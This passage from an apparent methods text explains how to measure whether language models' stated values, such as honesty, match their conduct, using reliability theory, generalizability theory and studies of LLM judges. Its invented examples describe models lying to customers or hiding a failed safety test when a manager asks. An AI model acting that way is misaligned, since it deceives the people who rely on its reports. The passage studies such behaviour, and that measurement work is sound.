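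That criterion doesn't work for questions about values, which have no correct answer. A reasonable substitute is to ask raters whether someone could sensibly agree with one version and disagree with the other. If so, the versions differ in meaning. Romanou and colleagues also had people rate the quality of paraphrases, and included some deliberately bad ones, about 5% of the sample, to check that the raters used the whole scale. For value questions, the deliberately bad paraphrases could be ones that stay close to the original wording but change the moral issue.

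Every model should then answer every version, preferably several times. If model A gets one set of wordings and model B another, differences between wordings will look like differences between models. Li and Ni measured this risk by splitting each model's benchmark results into two halves that used different combinations of instruction wording and option order. When they pooled all the results for the comparison, one half came out as the winner in 18.7% of splits, although both halves came from the same model. Adding more test questions would not remove this kind of error.

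### Shared shifts and model-specific shifts

A new wording can change scores in two ways that affect a correlation differently. In this invented example, three models answer the honesty questionnaire in its original wording and a second one. The last two columns show two possible sets of scores for the second wording.

| Model | Original wording | Second wording, shared shift | Second wording, model-specific shifts |
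|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| C | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Average | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The average falls by 0.4 in both outcomes. In the shared shift, every model drops by 0.4, so the models keep their order and the two wordings correlate perfectly. In the other outcome, A drops by 0.4, B by 0.6 and C by 0.2, so B and C swap ranks and the correlation between the wordings is only .50.

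A shared shift does not affect the correlation between stated and enacted honesty if all the models answered the same wordings, but it makes any claim about absolute levels depend on the wording. If a study counts a model as professing honesty when it scores 4 or more, two of the three models qualify under the original wording and none under the second. Shifts that differ between models distort both the correlation and claims about absolute levels.

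Because the intraclass correlation used for repeated runs counts a shared shift as error, it gives the first two columns of scores a between-model and a within-model mean square of .08 each. The reliability is therefore zero, even though the order of the models is perfectly stable. To measure how well a wording preserves the order, the researcher first subtracts each wording's average from its scores, which removes the shared shift. What remains after also allowing for each model's average is the *leftover mean square*, and for *k* wordings

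> reliability of one wording = (between − leftover) ÷ [between + (k − 1) × leftover]

With the shared shift, the leftover is zero and the reliability is 1. With the model-specific shifts, the between-model mean square is .06 and the leftover is .02, so the reliability is .04 ÷ .08, or .50. The Spearman–Brown formula applies to wordings as it does to runs, so averaging four such wordings would raise the reliability to .80.

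This second version (the crossed, or two-way, form) is right for a correlation across models that all answered the same wordings. If different models answered different wordings, as happens when someone combines results from several papers, the shared shift adds error and the first version is the better choice.

Whether a shift is shared also depends on whether the comparison is between models or between values within a model. Suppose a new wording lowers every model's honesty score by 0.4 and leaves its kindness score alone. This doesn't affect comparisons between models, but within every model honesty has dropped relative to kindness, so the order of the values may have changed.

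### Ten runs, thirty prompts and twelve models

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the noise from runs and from prompts separately and compared both with the differences between models. They asked 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, on subjects such as happiness, trust, national pride and whether abortion is justifiable. Nine of the models were small open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

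For run noise, each model answered each question ten times with the same prompt and different random seeds. For prompt noise, it answered once under each of 30 system prompts. These combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a typical individual". The signal was the standard deviation between the 12 models' average answers. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated

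> noise-to-signal ratio = (standard deviation across runs + standard deviation across prompts) ÷ standard deviation between models

Three of the 120 combinations had too few answers because the models refused. Of the remaining 117, the ratio exceeded 1 in 49 (42%) and exceeded 2 in 14. The median was 0.87. Larger models were not always more stable. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, while GPT-4o-mini's did so on two. AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, had the highest ratio, 5.56, on abortion.

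A ratio of 1 corresponds to fairly low reliability. If all the noise comes from prompts, the noise and the signal have equal variances, and a single answer has a reliability of .50. If runs and prompts each contribute half, their variances add up to half of the signal's, and the reliability is .67. (Both figures assume that all the models are equally noisy.) Averaging over 30 prompts would raise even .50 to .97, so these results mainly show the risk of relying on one prompt.

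The published standard deviations can also be used to make a rough estimate of each question's reliability across prompts, which is the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance across prompts. The estimate is about .76 for the justifiability of homosexuality and about .47 for abortion. A few unstable models strongly affect these estimates. AceGPT-7B alone accounts for about 60% of the variance across prompts on abortion, and it gave a usable answer to only 9 of the 30 prompts.

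Changing the tone had some effects that the models shared and others that differed between them. Nguyen and Ahmad placed the models on a two-dimensional map of cultural values that also includes countries. The combative tone moved the models towards secular values by an average of 0.51 units. But Mistral-7B's largest shift from a change of tone was 2.41 units, about the distance between some countries, while Qwen2.5-3B's was only 0.11 units.

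A model can also be unstable on a question and still be distinguishable from the others. When asked about homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its reference answer under 25 of the 29 other prompts, but its ratio was only 0.57 because the models' averages were far apart.

The study is a limited measure of paraphrase reliability because its 30 prompts reworded the instructions around each question but not the question itself. Some rewordings also arguably changed what was being asked, since "a world citizen" might reasonably express less national pride than "an average person". The researchers sampled GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at the default temperature, so the variation across prompts for these models already included run noise, and adding the two counts some of that noise twice. They ran Claude with deterministic settings, so its run noise was zero.

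Rewording a question can change how noisy its answers are. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about the "role" of God to get around refusals by AceGPT-7B, and this was the noisiest of the ten questions, with a median ratio of 1.45. The median fell to 0.95 when they restored the survey's original wording, which asks how important God is in the respondent's life. Refusals also need careful handling. Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and counting those refusals as zero variation would have made it look perfectly reliable on both.

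### Dividing the variance between items, prompts and runs

If a model answers each wording only once, some of the variation that seems to come from wording is really run noise. Romanou and colleagues add a part for wording to the division of variance that Wang used, which for a single model gives

> total variance = variance between items + variance between wordings of the same item + variance between runs of the same wording

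Estimating the last part requires repeated runs, but the researchers made only one run per wording, so they describe their estimate of the wording part as an upper bound. By this estimate, their alterations accounted for about half of the variance in whether most open-weight models answered correctly, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Subtraction can separate the variance due to wording from the variance between repeated runs. Suppose a model rates its honesty once under each of ten wordings, and the ratings have a variance of .10. If repeated runs of a single wording have a variance of .06, then wording accounts for only .04. Without the repeated runs, the researcher would have attributed the whole .10 to wording. The estimated ceiling on agreement might still be right, since both kinds of noise lower it, but the remedy would be different because more runs of the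 same wording reduce only the .06.

The Brittlebench shares don't carry over directly to value questionnaires. Brittlebench's questions have correct answers, and its alterations include typos and stray quotation marks that no careful questionnaire would contain. Harsher alterations would automatically produce a larger share. Paraphrasing alone did less damage for most models. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful of three kinds of paraphrase lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.38 percentage points and that of GPT-5 by 5.66. The shift differs by model, but its size is uncertain because the 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from 0.69 to 12.35.

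The models' order was also fairly stable under paraphrasing. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open-weight models before and after each alteration, with no worked examples in the prompt. The average rank correlation for each of the three kinds of paraphrase was between .84 and .89, compared with .63 when they added blank lines around the question. But these models differed a good deal in ability, and more similar models would change order more easily.

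### Deciding what counts as noise

Li and Ni give a rule for deciding which differences to average over. They use *facet* to mean any feature of the set-up that a researcher could vary. If the researcher names the facet's setting when reporting a result, the facet is a *protocol*, and the researcher reports a separate result for each setting. If the researcher doesn't name the setting, and the settings are interchangeable, the facet is a *replicate*, and the researcher averages over it.

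The number of worked examples in a prompt is a protocol, because papers specify it when they report accuracy. Papers don't report accuracy for one particular wording of the instructions, so wording is a replicate, as the order of answer options usually is. Li and Ni advise deciding in advance which choices are protocols and which are replicates, so that researchers aren't tempted to call any inconvenient difference noise.

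Averaging over a protocol can hide a real reversal in which model scores higher. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Li and Ni found that Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points without worked examples but led by 16.6 points with two. The average puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points. They found 16 such reversals across four benchmarks, and pooling the results produced a single winner in 15 of them. Li and Ni recommend treating a doubtful facet as a protocol, because keeping two protocols separate when they actually agree only reduces statistical power somewhat.

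In a study of stated values and conduct, the two mistakes move the ceiling in opposite directions. Suppose the stated measure has a reliability of .90 across true paraphrases, but the researcher also includes versions that ask something different, and the estimated reliability drops to .50. If the enacted measure has a reliability of .40, the ceiling for a single version falls from .60 to .45. An observed correlation of .45 would then look like perfect agreement, when it is only three quarters of the correct ceiling.

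Treating real paraphrases as protocols leaves wording noise out of the calculation, so the ceiling for each wording is higher. This is legitimate as long as the conclusion is about that wording, but it is misleading if the researcher finds a shortfall under one wording and concludes that the model's stated values in general don't match its conduct.

### Hard cases

Some rewordings look like paraphrases but change the moral emphasis. "I would tell a user that their business plan has a serious flaw" and "I would tell a user that their business plan has a serious flaw, even if it crushed their hopes" are both about honesty, but the second sets it against kindness. A model that values both honesty and kindness could sensibly agree strongly with the first and only weakly with the second. If the ranking of models differs between the two versions, the difference may show which models give more weight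 to kindness. Researchers should therefore report the two versions separately or treat them as different items.

Rating scales and forced choices can produce different results. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in different countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries received the same score. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it ranked some countries above others, similar to what Mazeika and colleagues had found earlier with forced choices. Averaging the two sets of results would produce a weaker ranking that GPT-4o did not express in either format.

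The formats ask different questions, one of which allows indifference, so they count as protocols under Li and Ni's rule. The forced choices may still predict, for example, what the model does when it has to choose, but they don't show that it would express a preference if it could decline. The unanimous neutral answers aren't noise either. They are the same for every country, so with countries as the unit of analysis, their correlation with conduct is undefined however many times the researcher repeats the question.

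Reports can also name one setting and leave out another that affects the result. In Li and Ni's tests, Llama-3.2-3B did badly with two worked examples when they appeared in the same message as the question. Its accuracy rose from .67 to .89 when the same examples came as earlier turns of the conversation. A description of the protocol therefore needs to include where the examples appeared as well as how many there were. A report of a model's self-reported honesty is probably also incomplete if it omits the scale, the system prompt and whether the model reasoned before answering.

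Results can also vary with the length of the answer. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) inferred the value priorities of models from five families in two ways. In short answers, the models chose between two actions in everyday dilemmas. In long answers, they wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of preference, which Nair and Wang used to rank the underlying values. Across values, the priorities inferred from short and long answers correlated only weakly.

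Since an application may need either short or long answers, answer length is best treated as part of the measurement protocol. But the weak correlation between short and long answers may not be due to length alone, because the two methods also inferred values differently, one from choices and the other from the order of arguments. Measurement noise may also have lowered the correlation. The model olmo-7b had an especially weak correlation, and its long answers were also inconsistent when Nair and Wang sampled them repeatedly from the same prompts.

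## Variation between scenarios

Two dilemmas about honesty differ in more ways than two wordings of one question do. In the honesty example, the shop assistant risks a slightly smaller sale by telling the truth about the cheaper product, while the employee has to defy a manager over a failed safety test. The second dilemma has higher stakes, involves a different role, and sets honesty against obedience instead of profit. A model's reply depends on these details as well as on how honest the model generally is, so one reply is weak evidence of a general tendency.

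*Scenario variance* is the variation in a model's enacted score from one test situation to another. Some of it is harmless, because some dilemmas simply tempt every model more than others do. If all 25 models face the same dilemmas, this is a shared shift and doesn't affect the correlation. Once the researcher subtracts each dilemma's average, three parts remain:

> score in one run of one dilemma = general honesty + particular response to this dilemma + run noise

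A questionnaire score has the same three parts, but the middle one, variation between items, is usually smaller. Twenty short statements about honesty, all on the same scale, have far more in common than ten dilemmas do. This is often why the measure of behavior is noisier than the questionnaire.

### Estimating reliability over scenarios

The researcher can correlate the 25 models' scores on one dilemma with their scores on another, for each of the 45 pairs that ten dilemmas form. If the dilemmas have similar variances, the average of these correlations estimates the reliability of a single dilemma, which is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from general honesty. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of the average score over several dilemmas.

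| Average correlation between dilemmas | Reliability of 1 | Reliability of 10 | Reliability of 40 | Dilemmas needed for .80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | .05 | .34 | .68 | 76 |
| .10 | .10 | .53 | .82 | 36 |
| .30 | .30 | .81 | .94 | 10 |

An average correlation of .10 looks like almost nothing, yet forty such dilemmas measure general honesty about as well as the questionnaire does.

Random split halves give a similar result. The researcher randomly divides the ten dilemmas into two sets of five, averages each model's scores within each set, and correlates these averages across models. If the average correlation between dilemmas is .10, the halves should correlate at about .36, and adjusting for the halved length raises this to .53. The result of a single split depends on which dilemmas are grouped together, so it's better to average over several hundred splits.

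The two halves must contain different dilemmas. If each half includes a run of the safety-test dilemma, a model's particular response to that dilemma affects both scores, and the agreement between the halves overstates how reliably they measure general honesty. Contreras's halves were random sets of human ratings, so the same prompts may have appeared in both.

These estimates are imprecise when there are few models. With 25 models, the correlation between any two dilemmas has a margin of error of about ±.40, which makes single pairs nearly useless. For all ten dilemmas together, a reliability estimate of .53 has a 95% interval from about .2 to .75, by the usual approximation for normally distributed scores. If the questionnaire's reliability is .80, the ceiling on its correlation with the dilemma scores could then be anywhere from .40 to .77.

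The estimate also applies only to dilemmas like those in the test. Responses to ten dilemmas from one template, all set in shops, might correlate strongly with one another and still be a poor guide to honesty elsewhere. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between two tasks and then started on the one they chose. When the options were questions from the website Quora, two models' preferences among types of question typically correlated at .79. When the options were work assignments from different industries, the correlations were around .5 to .6, and for a few pairs they were near zero or slightly negative. Two models with similar preferences in one kind of situation may therefore differ in another, although some of the drop in correlation could be noise.

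### The same problem in people

Psychologists encountered this problem in people, and honesty was one of the first traits they tested. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Social–Cognitive Approach* describes studies from 1928 in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave children chances to be dishonest in different settings. Whether a child cheated on a test barely predicted whether the same child would steal money.

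In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, Walter Mischel used such findings to challenge the idea of personality traits in general. Correlations between single behaviors in different situations mostly fell between .1 and .3. He also proposed the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of .20 to .30 that researchers kept finding between a questionnaire and behavior measured another way. Later writers raised the upper limit to about .40.

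If a questionnaire has a reliability of .80 and a single act has a reliability of .10, the ceiling on their correlation is √(.80 × .10), or .28. If the act's reliability is .20, the ceiling is .40. So where researchers compared a questionnaire with a single act, a personality coefficient could be close to the highest correlation possible. Not all of the studies used single acts, though, so this can't explain every low correlation.

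Seymour Epstein made a similar point in 1979, using data instead of a formula. He averaged each person's behavior over many occasions and compared the result with an average over other occasions. Correlations between such averages often reach about .90, even when each average covers only a few days. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averages must cover 21 occasions to correlate at .90 if single acts correlate at .30, and 36 if single acts correlate at .20. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* explains that moods, circumstances and other passing influences on a single response largely cancel in an average.

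But this doesn't fully answer Mischel, because two ordinary weeks contain mostly the same situations. Someone who is talkative with friends and silent at work will have similar averages in both weeks, even though their behavior with friends doesn't predict their behavior at work. Mischel accepted that behavior was quite stable over time and denied only that it was consistent across situations. Testing his claim requires averaging over new situations, not just new days in the same situations.

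### Questionnaires and behavioral tasks

More recent research has compared questionnaires with laboratory tasks, such as pressing a button quickly but holding back when a stop signal appears. In *Large-scale analysis of test–retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*, Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019) had 150 people complete a large set of self-control questionnaires and tasks twice. The second session came an average of 115 days after the first, according to their 2017 poster, *A large-scale analysis of test-retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures*. Retest reliability was high for the questionnaires but not for the tasks, mainly because people differed less from one another on the tasks.

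Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, looked for broad factors behind questionnaire and task scores, each representing a group of scores that tend to rise and fall together. Twelve factors explained 58% of the variance in questionnaire scores, while five factors explained only 23% of the variance in task scores. Correcting for retest reliability raised these figures to 86% and 68%. The gap shrank by about half, which suggests that noise in the task scores caused much of it.

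Among the 522 people who took the tests once, task scores and questionnaire scores barely predicted each other. The tasks' unreliability explains part of this, but perhaps not all of it. People's scores on the five task factors were highly reliable but explained little about real-life outcomes linked to self-control, while the questionnaires predicted these outcomes moderately well. The outcomes were also self-reported, which may have favored the questionnaires.

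Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, also found weak correlations between the two kinds of measure in studies of self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity, with averages ranging from 0 to .20.

The first is low reliability. Tasks often have few trials, and performance varies with the person's mood, the noise and lighting in the room, and who else is present. Many tasks also come from experiments that aimed to produce the same effect in everyone. In the Stroop task, people name the color of the ink in which a word is printed, and nearly everyone is slower when the word "red" appears in another color. The effect is so uniform that it barely distinguishes one person from another. Hedge and colleagues named this the reliability paradox in 2018.

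A similar paradox probably affects tests of language models. A dilemma in which almost every model lies is a striking demonstration, but it adds almost nothing to a correlation across models because it leaves few differences between them for a questionnaire to predict. Dilemmas that split the models roughly in half are more useful for measuring that correlation.

The second reason is that the two measures involve different processes. A task puts someone in one unusual, tightly structured situation and often records the best they can do, while a questionnaire asks what they usually do across many loosely structured situations. For example, people who score high on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism describe themselves as low in empathy, but scores on these traits are unrelated to performance on highly reliable empathy tasks. These people may be able to recognize others' feelings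 without being inclined to care. Dang and colleagues also note that correcting for low reliability doesn't always raise the correlations between the two measures.

*Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* (2026) adds that a questionnaire covers a much longer period than one laboratory session. Even when the questions cover only the last four weeks, people have to average over many situations to answer them. A language model in a fresh conversation has no memory of its earlier conversations, so its answers don't summarize behavior it remembers. The human correlations are therefore a reason to be wary of noisy behavioral measures, but a poor guide to how well a model's answers should predict what it does.

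### Two views of a stable pattern

Averaging over scenarios treats a model's particular response to each dilemma as error, which not everyone accepts. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued in 1995 that people have stable patterns of the form "if this situation, then this act", and that these patterns are a large part of personality. *How Stable, Really?* describes their distinction between a "behavioral dispositions" approach, which looks for broad traits, and a "processing dynamics" approach, which tries to explain how behavior varies. In *From Personality and Assessment (1968) to Personality Science, 2009*, Mischel (2009) traces how the second approach grew out of the debate over his book.

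Suppose two models face the shop dilemma and the safety-test dilemma twenty times each:

| Model | Honest with the customer | Honest about the safety test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 70% |

Someone looking for a general disposition would conclude that A and B are equally honest. On Mischel and Shoda's view, this average omits the most informative part of the data, which is that A lies mainly when a manager asks it to and B lies mainly to make a sale.

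Smartphone data provide some evidence that people have stable patterns of behavior. *Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age* analyzed 28,692 days of phone use by 780 people, using daily profiles of how often and for how long each person used each app. Two daily profiles were much more alike when they came from the same person. Given six days of data on how often people opened each app, a model could identify which of the 780 people a new profile belonged to 35.8% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by guessing. An app isn't quite a situation, but the result shows that how people divide their behavior among activities can be highly individual.

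### Separating the pattern from noise

The researcher can't settle the dispute for any set of models until she has shown that their patterns are stable. If she runs each dilemma once and a model tells the customer the truth but lies about the safety test, the difference may be due to chance. A model with a 70% chance of being honest in each dilemma would produce this result 21% of the time (.70 × .30).

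Repeating each dilemma separates a model's particular response to that dilemma from run noise. Suppose that, across the 25 models, two runs of the same dilemma correlate at .60, while two different dilemmas correlate at .10. Scores on different dilemmas have only general honesty in common, so general honesty accounts for .10 of the variance in a single score. Two runs of the same dilemma also have each model's particular response to it in common, so that response accounts for another .50. The remaining .40 is run noise.

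For *k* dilemmas with *n* runs each, there are now two reliabilities:

> reliability as a measure of general honesty = .10 ÷ [.10 + .50/*k* + .40/(*k* × *n*)]

> reliability as a measure of honesty in these *k* dilemmas = (.10 + .50/*k*) ÷ [.10 + .50/*k* + .40/(*k* × *n*)]

The only difference is that the second formula counts the particular responses as true variance.

| Dilemmas | Runs of each | Reliability for general honesty | Reliability for honesty in these dilemmas |
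|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | .10 | .60 |
| 1 | 20 | .16 | .97 |
| 10 | 1 | .53 | .79 |
| 10 | 20 | .66 | .99 |
| 40 | 1 | .82 | .92 |
| 200 | 1 | .96 | .98 |

Running one dilemma twenty times barely improves the measure of general honesty. Ten dilemmas with twenty runs each require as many replies as 200 dilemmas with one run each, but they measure general honesty with a reliability of .66 instead of .96. Writing 200 good dilemmas is harder than repeating ten, though, and a few repetitions are still necessary to estimate how much of the variation is between dilemmas and how much is between runs of the same dilemma.

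Repeated runs all use the same text, so if model A lies about the safety test in most of them, it may be deferring to the manager or reacting to an accidental phrase in the prompt. Testing A on several dilemmas in which a manager asks for a lie but the other details differ would help to distinguish these explanations. If A lies in most of these dilemmas, its lying is tied to the type of situation rather than to the wording of one prompt.

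How much a person's behavior varies between situations can depend on the trait. In *Variance Decomposition of the Continuous Assessment of Interpersonal Dynamics (CAID) system*, raters watched parents and teenagers interact in several situations. Ratings of warmth in one situation had a reliability of .85 for that situation but only .58 for warmth across situations. For dominance, the figures were .94 and .93. One situation was therefore enough to measure how dominant someone generally was, but not how warm. Similarly, a researcher who has shown that one of a model's values is steady across scenarios can't assume that another is.

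### When a difference counts as a gap

The two views set different ceilings for the same data. With ten dilemmas, twenty runs of each and a questionnaire reliability of .80, the ceiling is .73 if the target is general honesty and .89 if it is honesty in these ten dilemmas. An observed correlation of .65 would be about 90% of the first ceiling and 73% of the second. (In the terms of Li and Ni's rule, scenarios are replicates on the first view and protocols on the second.)

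Falling short of the higher ceiling doesn't by itself show that the models misdescribe themselves, because the questionnaire covered honesty in general and could hardly predict which models would lie for a manager and which for a sale. Even models that described their general honesty perfectly would be expected to reach only .73. On Mischel and Shoda's view, a fairer test would use statements about specific situations, such as "I would report a failed safety test even if my manager told me not to", and compare each answer with conduct in the matching dilemmas.

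The views also lead to different conclusions about a single model. Suppose model A agrees strongly with that statement and then hides the failed test in 55% of runs. Someone interested in general honesty would treat this as weak evidence, because it is only one dilemma out of many. Someone interested in patterns would count it as a gap between what A says and what it does if it recurs in other dilemmas of the same type, even though A behaves well with customers.

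The better view depends on what the result is for. A company that wants to rank models for varied office work could reasonably use the average. But a factory that wants a model to write its safety reports should care much more about how the model responds to managers, because a high average over ten dilemmas could lead it to trust a model that is unsafe for that job.

### Noise from raters and judges

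A questionnaire rating needs no interpretation, but a reply to a dilemma has to be scored for honesty. Researchers often use another language model, known as a judge, to score it. Judges disagree with one another, which adds noise that researchers can't detect by rerunning the tested model.

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, measured such disagreement in detail, though for financial texts rather than values. Seven inexpensive models from different companies read the question-and-answer portions of 1,946 earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts. Each model scored every call on 13 measures, such as sentiment, clarity and political risk, with the same instructions and a temperature of zero.

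The rankings from two judges correlated at .52 on average. Agreement was high for sentiment (.85) and low for integrity (.32), which is the measure closest to a value. The variance in scores divided almost evenly into three parts:

- 34% came from differences between calls on which the judges agreed.
- 33% came from some judges giving higher scores than others overall.
- 32% came from judges responding differently to particular calls.

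If the same judge scores everything, the second part shifts all the scores together, so it affects levels but not rankings. The average of all seven judges had a mean reliability of .84 for ranking calls and .72 for their absolute scores. For integrity, the figures were .76 and .51. The choice of judge therefore affects a statement such as "this model behaves honestly 80% of the time" more than a statement that one model is more honest than another.

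Some of the disagreement was about what counts as political risk. In one call, managers of the retailer Best Buy discussed tariffs. OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and gave the call .75 for political risk, while Alibaba's Qwen model also mentioned them but gave it zero. Judges of honesty could similarly disagree about whether a tactful omission is a lie.

Stricter instructions didn't necessarily help. Agreement was lowest, at .23, for a measure with an explicit rule, which was to divide the number of specific details, such as names and dates, by the number of words. The judges were very bad at counting words. Some reported a tenth of the true number, and one reported more than twice the true number. Using the true word count raised agreement to .47, so it makes sense to leave counting to ordinary software. The judges' reported confidence didn't help identify reliable scores. When both judges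 in a pair were relatively confident, agreement fell slightly, from .52 to .48. Newer and more capable models disagreed less, but a substantial gap remained.

These figures describe single texts. In the honesty example, each model's score is an average over ten replies, so a judge's errors on individual replies partly cancel out. But if a judge mistakes a confident style for honesty, it will overrate the same models in every dilemma, and adding dilemmas won't correct that. Using several judges from different companies could help, unless they all make the same mistake.

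Wang and colleagues' research on preferences comes closer to values. All 20 models labeled features of the questions, including whether an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Their agreement averaged .57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ranged from .30 to .82 depending on the feature. Preference scores also depended on whose labels were used. Scores based on a model's own labels correlated at only .64 with scores based on the majority's.

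No judge had to score the choices, because each model named its preferred task in the first line of its reply. This removes rater noise, but several models strongly favored an option because of its position in the list. Wang and colleagues randomized the order and estimated this bias so they could remove it. Researchers can use the same design for some dilemmas about honesty, for example by having the model choose which of two reports to file. It is less suitable for subtler conduct, such as how much of the truth a model volunteers to a customer.

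## Combining the sources of noise to find the ceiling

Runs, wordings and scenarios all add noise to the same study, and a researcher can make only a limited number of calls to each model. Whether she should write more scenarios or repeat the ones she has depends on how much noise each source adds, so she has to estimate all three together.

*Generalizability theory* is a method for combining the sources of noise. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues presented it in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, and Robert Brennan's textbook *Generalizability Theory* followed in 2001. Classical test theory has one error term, while generalizability theory has a separate term for each source of error. Anyone who uses generalizability theory has to decide what counts as a repetition of the measurement. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*,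 note that people who use the classical formulas often choose one without seriously considering this.

### Estimating the components

The simplest data to analyze come from a *crossed design*, in which every model is tested on every scenario the same number of times. The researcher then divides the total variation in scores into *variance components*, each from one source. The honesty dilemmas have four: *models* (differences in general honesty, the true variance), *scenarios* (differences in how much dishonesty the dilemmas elicit across all models), *model by scenario* (differences in how particular models respond to particular dilemmas) and *runs*.

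Suppose 25 models face ten dilemmas, three times each. The calculation uses mean squares, as the intraclass correlation did. Each mean square mixes several components, so the researcher starts with the one that contains only run noise and works upwards by subtraction. (The scale in this invented example makes the true variance equal to 1.)

| Source | Mean square | What it contains | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
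| Runs | 2 | runs | 2.0 |
| Model by scenario | 14 | runs + 3 × model by scenario | (14 − 2) ÷ 3 = 4.0 |
| Scenarios | 239 | runs + 3 × model by scenario + 75 × scenarios | (239 − 14) ÷ 75 = 3.0 |
| Models | 44 | runs + 3 × model by scenario + 30 × models | (44 − 14) ÷ 30 = 1.0 |

Each multiplier is the number of replies in the corresponding average. Each model gave 3 replies to each dilemma, 30 in all, and the 25 models together gave 75 replies to each dilemma.

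With only one run of each dilemma, the researcher couldn't separate the 4.0 from the 2.0 and would see a single component of 6.0. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, has this limitation. Its 14,400 scores include only one for each combination of conditions, so it counts the most complex interaction as error.

### Two ways to spend thirty calls

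Now suppose the questionnaire also has a true variance of 1, with components of .30 for model by wording and .60 for runs. The researcher can afford 30 calls per model for each measure, where one call to the questionnaire covers all its items. The reliability of the stated measure is

> models ÷ (models + model by wording ÷ number of wordings + runs ÷ total number of calls)

The enacted measure has the same formula, with scenarios in place of wordings.

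She could choose one wording and one dilemma and run each 30 times. The questionnaire's error is then .30 + .60 ÷ 30 = .32, which gives a reliability of 1 ÷ 1.32, or .76. The dilemma's error is 4.0 + 2.0 ÷ 30 = 4.07, for a reliability of .20. The ceiling is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, or .39.

Or she could run six wordings five times each and thirty dilemmas once each. The questionnaire's error drops to .30 ÷ 6 + .60 ÷ 30 = .07 and the dilemmas' error to 4.0 ÷ 30 + 2.0 ÷ 30 = .20. The reliabilities are now .93 and .83, and the ceiling is .88.

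| Questionnaire | Dilemmas | Reliabilities | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording × 30 runs | 1 dilemma × 30 runs | .76 and .20 | .39 |
| 2 wordings × 15 runs | 5 dilemmas × 6 runs | .85 and .54 | .68 |
| 6 wordings × 5 runs | 30 dilemmas × 1 run | .93 and .83 | .88 |
| 30 wordings × 1 run | 30 dilemmas × 1 run | .97 and .83 | .90 |

Every row uses the same number of calls and reduces run noise by the same amount; only the number of different prompts changes. Repeating one prompt can't remove noise that comes from the choice of prompt, so with one wording and one dilemma the ceiling would stay at .39 even after a million runs.

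### Order and absolute level

The 3.0 for scenarios played no part in these reliabilities, because it is a shift that all the models share. It does matter for a claim about levels, such as "this model is honest 80% of the time". Generalizability theory therefore has two coefficients:

> generalizability coefficient = models ÷ (models + noise that can change the models' order)

> dependability coefficient = models ÷ (models + all noise, including shifts that the models share)

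With thirty dilemmas, the generalizability coefficient is the .83 already calculated. The dependability coefficient adds 3.0 ÷ 30 to the error and comes to 1 ÷ 1.30, or .77. With one dilemma run thirty times, the generalizability coefficient is .20 and the dependability coefficient is .12.

When all the models face the same dilemmas, the generalizability coefficient is the right one for calculating the ceiling. When each model gets its own random selection, the dependability coefficient is the right one, because some models will get easier dilemmas than others. A crossed pilot supplies the variance components for both cases, as Lee and Harris explain, so the researcher can choose between them after the pilot.

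### Planning the main study

To plan a study this way, a researcher first does a small crossed pilot, with everything run at least twice. She estimates the components, puts different numbers of wordings, scenarios and runs into the formula, and picks a design she has the resources to run. Lee and Harris call the pilot a generalizability study and the choice of design a decision study.

She should calculate the ceiling before collecting the main data, because she may find that the study isn't worth running. With 25 models and a ceiling of .39, the observed correlation would fall between about −.01 and .68 in 95% of studies even if agreement were perfect, so she would learn almost nothing from a result near zero. With a ceiling of .88, the range is about .75 to .95, so a result near zero would be strong evidence of a real gap.

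If new scenarios cost nothing, the best plan is to run as many as possible once each. But someone has to write and check each one, and at some point it is cheaper to repeat the old ones. The most precise design for a given budget has

> runs per scenario = √[(cost of a new scenario ÷ cost of one run) × (runs component ÷ model-by-scenario component)]

Suppose writing a dilemma costs as much as running it 40 times on all the models. The formula gives √(40 × 2.0 ÷ 4.0), or about 4.5, so she should run each dilemma four or five times. If writing a dilemma costs only as much as two runs, she needs to run each one only once.

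Better planning doesn't remove a bias that is the same in every repetition. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, gives the example of a judge that favors answers because of their position.

### Negative estimates and small numbers of models

Because the method works by subtraction, it can produce a negative variance, which is impossible. Some results in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) illustrate this. The study gave five models 500 questions that tempt a model to agree with the user's views. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which are programs that organize a model's work into several steps. These are the percentages of answers that resisted the temptation:

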